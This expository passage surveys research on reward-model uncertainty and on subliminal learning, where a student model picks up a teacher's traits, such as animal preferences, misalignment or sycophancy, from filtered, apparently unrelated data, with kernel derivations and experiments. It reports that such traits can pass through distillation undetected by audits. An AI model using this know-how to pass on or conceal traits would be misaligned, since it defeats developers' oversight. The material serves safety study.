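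Halder and Pehlevan also find a best temperature when the reward is wrong, because less decisive selection limits how far a wrong reward can shift the output. A perfect reward isn't always the best one. At a positive temperature, selection corrects only part of the regression's bias, so a reward whose target lies slightly beyond the truth, on the side away from the bias, gives a lower error.

They compared these predictions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. With a weak general-purpose judge, there was a best number of samples and a best temperature, and a better prompt for the judge lowered the best temperature. With a specialised model that checks every step, the error fell almost steadily as a power of k, but the exponent wasn't 2. Their more general theory allows other exponents, depending on how much probability the model gives to answers near the correct one, but they fitted the exponent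 to the data. They describe the agreement as qualitative.

*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that methods which favour familiar answers can be too conservative and miss better answers that are only slightly unusual. With frozen features, the uncertainty term indicates which unusual answers are risky, but it is less reliable if the features can change.

### When the features change

In a footnote, Zhu and colleagues concede that real reward models, such as the one behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, train the features along with the last layer. Training the features can hide uncertainty as well as reduce it. Suppose quality and length always rise together in the comparisons, so the compared answers differ only along (1, 1). An answer with quality −1 and length 3 has a large component in the direction (1, −1), and the uncertainty term is unlimited because the data contain no information about that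 direction. A reward model that trains its features might merge quality and length into their average, since it can fit the comparisons without keeping them apart. The average of −1 and 3 is 1, a value that the data cover well, so the model would then give a bad, long answer a good score with low uncertainty.

Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. This helps if each model conflates different features, but not if they all start from the same pretrained network and conflate quality with length.

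In standard RLHF, the reward model is a separate network from the language model, and developers usually freeze it before reinforcement learning begins. The language model's features can then change completely without altering φ or Σ. Its answers may drift into poorly covered directions, but the uncertainty term still reflects this drift.

In DPO, the implicit reward is proportional to the log of the ratio of the current model's probability for an answer to the reference model's, so every update that changes the language model's features also changes the reward's features. An uncertainty estimate from before training therefore goes out of date, as does the kernel in the one-step decomposition. Huang and colleagues limit their theory to supervised fine-tuning on limited data with a fairly stable kernel, and suggest that lasting alignment may require changes large enough to leave that regime.

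## Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait from training data that appear unrelated to it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. They instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the lists, after which the student also came to prefer owls.

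Developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones, a practice called distillation. Cloud's team found that misaligned behaviour can spread this way, so a developer who removes every harmful answer from the existing model's outputs may still pass on its misalignment.

### Number lists and noise images

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the language-model experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher instructed to love cats. They kept only outputs made up of whole numbers below 1,000 and fine-tuned the student on up to 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats in 91.1% of 2,000 answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a control student trained on number lists from a teacher without the instruction.

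Preferences for most animals transfer less reliably. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes transferred in Cloud's tests on open models, though Nief's team got several others to transfer with different training settings. Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

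Cloud's team also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten class outputs, one per digit, and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns from labelled digits through its class outputs alone, but its auxiliary outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Although trained only on noise, the students classified 55.3% of test digits correctly on average, with a range from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

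### One step from a shared start

Let Δ be the small change that training has made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be the table of gradients of the auxiliary outputs at the shared start, with one row for each output on each noise image. To first order, the teacher's auxiliary outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. With squared loss and learning rate η, the student's first gradient step is

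η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. The matrix JᵀJ has the form MMᵀ, with M = Jᵀ, and such a matrix never turns a vector by more than a right angle. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's training left the auxiliary outputs unchanged. Cloud's team proved a theorem of this kind. If the teacher has taken a single gradient step on some loss, Δ points straight down that loss, and so the student's step can't raise it to first order. The calculation never requires the noise images to resemble digits.

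Suppose a network has two trained parameters, a hidden weight u and a class weight v. On an input of 1, its class output is uv and its auxiliary output is u. The teacher and student both start at u = 1 and v = 2, where the gradient of the class output is (2, 1) and that of the auxiliary output is (1, 0). The teacher adds 0.1 times the class gradient to its parameters, which gives u = 1.2 and v = 2.1. This raises its class output from 2 to 2.52 and its auxiliary output from 1 to 1.2. The student then trains only on the teacher's auxiliary output. With a learning rate of 0.5, it closes half of the gap and reaches u = 1.1, while v stays at 2. Its class output therefore also rises, from 2 to 2.2.

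The kernel value between the two outputs is (2, 1) · (1, 0) = 2, and it is a factor in both steps. The teacher's step changes the auxiliary output by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the student's step then changes the class output by 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. A kernel value of −2 would give the same change in the class output, because the two minus signs would cancel. If the student keeps training until it matches the auxiliary output exactly, its class output reaches 2.4, or 77% of the teacher's gain. It can't recover the rest because the auxiliary output carries no information about v.

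Now keep the same teacher but start the student elsewhere:

| Student's start (u, v) | First change in u | Class output before | Class output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), shared with the teacher | +0.10 | 2 | 2.2 |
| (1.5, 2) | −0.15 | 3 | 2.7 |
| (1, −2) | +0.10 | −2 | −2.2 |

A student that starts at (1.5, 2) moves in the opposite direction from the teacher, because its auxiliary output starts above the teacher's. A student that starts at (1, −2) moves u in the same direction as the teacher, but its kernel value is −2 while the teacher's was 2, so the signs no longer cancel and the class output falls. Some other starting points would raise the class output, but only by chance.

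The guarantee also depends on plain gradient descent. With Adam, which most of these experiments use, a student can move opposite to its teacher's change even when both start from the same parameters. Suppose the auxiliary output has the gradient (3, −1) and the teacher's change was (1, 2). A plain gradient step follows the gradient, whose inner product with the teacher's change is 1. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the gradient, so it goes along (1, −1), and the inner product is −1.

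### A kernel between two kinds of output

Li and colleagues restate the result in terms of outputs, using the one-step decomposition that Ren and Sutherland applied to fine-tuning. Their cross-task kernel consists of the inner products between the gradients of the class outputs on a digit and those of the auxiliary outputs on a noise image. Both sets of outputs read the same last hidden layer, through separate weight matrices W_z and W_h. The kernel is therefore

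M = W_z K W_hᵀ

where K is the kernel of the hidden layer's activations between the digit and the noise image. After one teacher step on the digit and one student step on the noise, the student's class outputs on the digit have changed by MMᵀ times the direction that lowers the teacher's loss, scaled by the two learning rates. Li and colleagues draw three predictions from this formula and test them on digit networks.

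The first is that transfer needs a shared start. They used one hidden layer of 100 neurons, 20 auxiliary outputs and a teacher with 96.4% accuracy:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Shared start | 75.2% |
| Different start | 9.5% |
| Shared start, hidden layer frozen | 8.4% |
| Shared start, both output layers frozen | 73.1% |
| No training | 8.4% |

The two rows with frozen layers confirm that the transfer runs through the hidden layer.

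The formula also implies that having few auxiliary outputs limits the transfer, because the rank of M can't exceed the number of outputs. Accuracy did rise steeply between one and ten outputs, then levelled off at up to 83%. The forum user zroe1, in *zroe1's Shortform*, similarly found that a student learns about as many new directions as it has auxiliary outputs. But this limit on rank applies to each noise image separately. Different images activate different neurons, so their contributions can add up to many more directions. More noise images can therefore partly make up for fewer outputs, and *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reached about 83% with a single auxiliary output by using enough of them.

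The last prediction is that noise should work better than structured inputs. Uniform and Gaussian noise gave the highest accuracy, real digits gave lower accuracy, and digits with shuffled pixels or a constant grey image did worse still or failed. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the gradients of structured inputs are nearly at right angles to those of the task data. This explanation is odd for real digits, which are the task data, because their gradients should overlap with those of other digits more than the gradients of noise do. Their other suggestion, that noise covers more directions in the hidden layer, is more plausible.

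The ordering was similar in Qwen. The student named cats 90.8% of the time after training on number lists, 63.1% after answers to strings of random words, and 34.3% after answers to medical questions. However, the medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, so the difference may be due to their lack of variety rather than their subject.

### From one step to many

Real teachers and students take thousands of steps, but in a linearised model the student's total movement would never oppose the teacher's. Along each eigenvector of JᵀJ, the student copies a fraction of the teacher's change that grows with training but stays between 0 and 1, by the same rule that applied to students of weak teachers. However, the student's output on a particular digit may still get worse.

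In a real network, the gradients change during training. Li and colleagues split the student's progress on a digit into three terms. One keeps the form MMᵀ, another comes from the change in the gradients, and the third comes from the teacher's steps on other images. They argue that the last two behave like noise and average out over many steps, but they don't prove it.

Measurements give this some support. Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient for classifying digits throughout training. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps, but its average was only 0.0075. When they removed the shared component from each step where it was positive, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This test probably exaggerates the role of the shared component, because they did not alter the steps that harmed digit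 classification, so the remaining updates pushed the student away from the task.

The study also tested a proposed defence, a penalty that keeps the student close to its original outputs early in training and then fades. Accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 49.0%. In a linearised model, such a temporary penalty delays learning but does not change the final result.

Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that students improved at first as their teachers moved further from the shared starting point, because the signal grew stronger. Beyond some distance the students got worse, which Zhang and Chen attribute to the linear approximation breaking down.

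In a second experiment, Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and clothing, then continued training each teacher with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the network as it was before the swap and learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. To predict how much of the swap would transfer to the student, they used kernel ridge regression with the NTK to calculate the smallest parameter change that reproduces the teacher's digit outputs. For a network with four hidden neurons, the prediction was 45% and the student confused trousers and sandals 41% as often as its teacher, both with a margin of about 17 points. For small convolutional networks, both the prediction and the result were close to zero. A shared starting point is therefore not sufficient for transfer, because the outputs that the student copies also have to reflect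 the relevant part of the teacher's change.

### Transfer without a shared start

A shared start isn't strictly necessary either. In the digit task, Brockers and colleagues redrew the students' hidden layers but kept the teacher's original output weights. With enough auxiliary outputs, the students still learned to classify digits, even when they had an extra hidden layer or were convolutional networks. But when the researchers redrew the class weights, accuracy stayed at chance however many auxiliary outputs there were, as the third row of the two-parameter table would suggest.

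In their explanation, the auxiliary outputs are a random projection of the hidden layer, so a student that matches them on enough noise images has to build hidden activations like the teacher's. The shared class weights can then turn those activations into class predictions. The one-step kernel result doesn't cover this process, because the student's hidden layers start out unrelated to the teacher's. In Li's test with a different initialization, the output weights differed too, which probably explains why transfer failed completely.

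Transfer between different models also occurs in language models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small Pythia models on number lists and counted the students that preferred the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% passed, far more than expected by chance, but the effect was usually very weak, with a median gain of 0.8 points among those that passed.

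The advantage of a shared start disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers. But those probabilities include probabilities for animal names. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training loss, transfer dropped sharply, and there was almost no transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one.

### What carries the trait in language models

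Several researchers look for the cause in particular tokens. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". This resembles how DPO raised "Yes" when it favoured "No" over "Never". But Simon Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding entangled tokens. They traced most of the signal to the roughly 5% of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different numbers. This fits the kernel account, since a student learns nothing from a token it already predicts the same way as the teacher.

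The two groups may also have studied different ways that traits pass through the data. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia models still showed 40% to 92% of the transfer, and OLMo models 5% to 36%. In earlier tests on larger, instruction-tuned models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect.

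Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its internal activations. They measured how an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations on average, and found that fine-tuning shifts the student's in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost nothing transferred. Their account also helps predict which animal preferences transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, those whose vectors most changed the model's stated preference tended to transfer best (correlation 0.75). The general kernel argument can't make such predictions until someone measures the kernel for each trait.

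Steering vectors do not fully explain how traits are passed on, though. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the steering vector in students whose teachers they had steered directly, but not in students whose teachers had been given an instruction. Part of the disagreement with Blank's team may come from how the two groups computed their vectors. Blank's team measured the effect of the instruction, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used the model's activations when it was asked to talk about the animal.

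Hadley and Gultepe suggest treating the teacher as a nearly random network, whose preference for cats changes the numbers it generates through meaningless quirks in its weights. When they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, transfer increased 1.9-fold in a Gemma model and 1.3-fold in a Llama model. If the numbers carried real associations, such as nine for a cat's nine lives, noise should have weakened transfer. In the kernel derivation, too, the link between the preference and the numbers need not be meaningful, but the derivation doesn't predict that noise would strengthen transfer.

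A student may show its teacher's trait more often when the test question follows the same prompt as the training examples, and the kernel account can explain why. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's default system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) before every example. In one setting, the student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the same prompt preceded the question and in 12.9% when no prompt did, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A shared prompt adds the same tokens to the training and test inputs, which should make their gradients more alike.

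Transfer in these experiments was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished when Nief's team trained all the weights, which is harder to explain. If LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, as Malladi and colleagues argue, both should transfer the trait. Blank and colleagues likewise saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, or with plain gradient descent in place of Adam. The gradient descent failure is especially hard to reconcile with the one-step theorem, which covers plain gradient descent but not Adam. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer both with full fine-tuning and with plain gradient descent after a search for suitable settings, and Tang and colleagues found transfer when they used the two together in a small Pythia model. The failures were therefore probably due to the training settings rather than a basic requirement for LoRA or Adam.

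Madl (2026) argues in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that traits travel by different routes, and that the route determines how a developer could detect them. In digit networks, the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total change predicted transfer with a rank correlation of about 0.95. A developer can compute this cosine before training the student. In language models, the same check is unreliable for a preference for a single word. Such a preference travels through similarities between word vectors in the output layer and doesn't depend on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Madl could remove it by making the word's vector perpendicular to those of its neighbours. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, travelled mainly through the layers below the output layer. Students acquired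 about 63% of the teacher's effect even though the training loss excluded words that signal agreement or correction, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.
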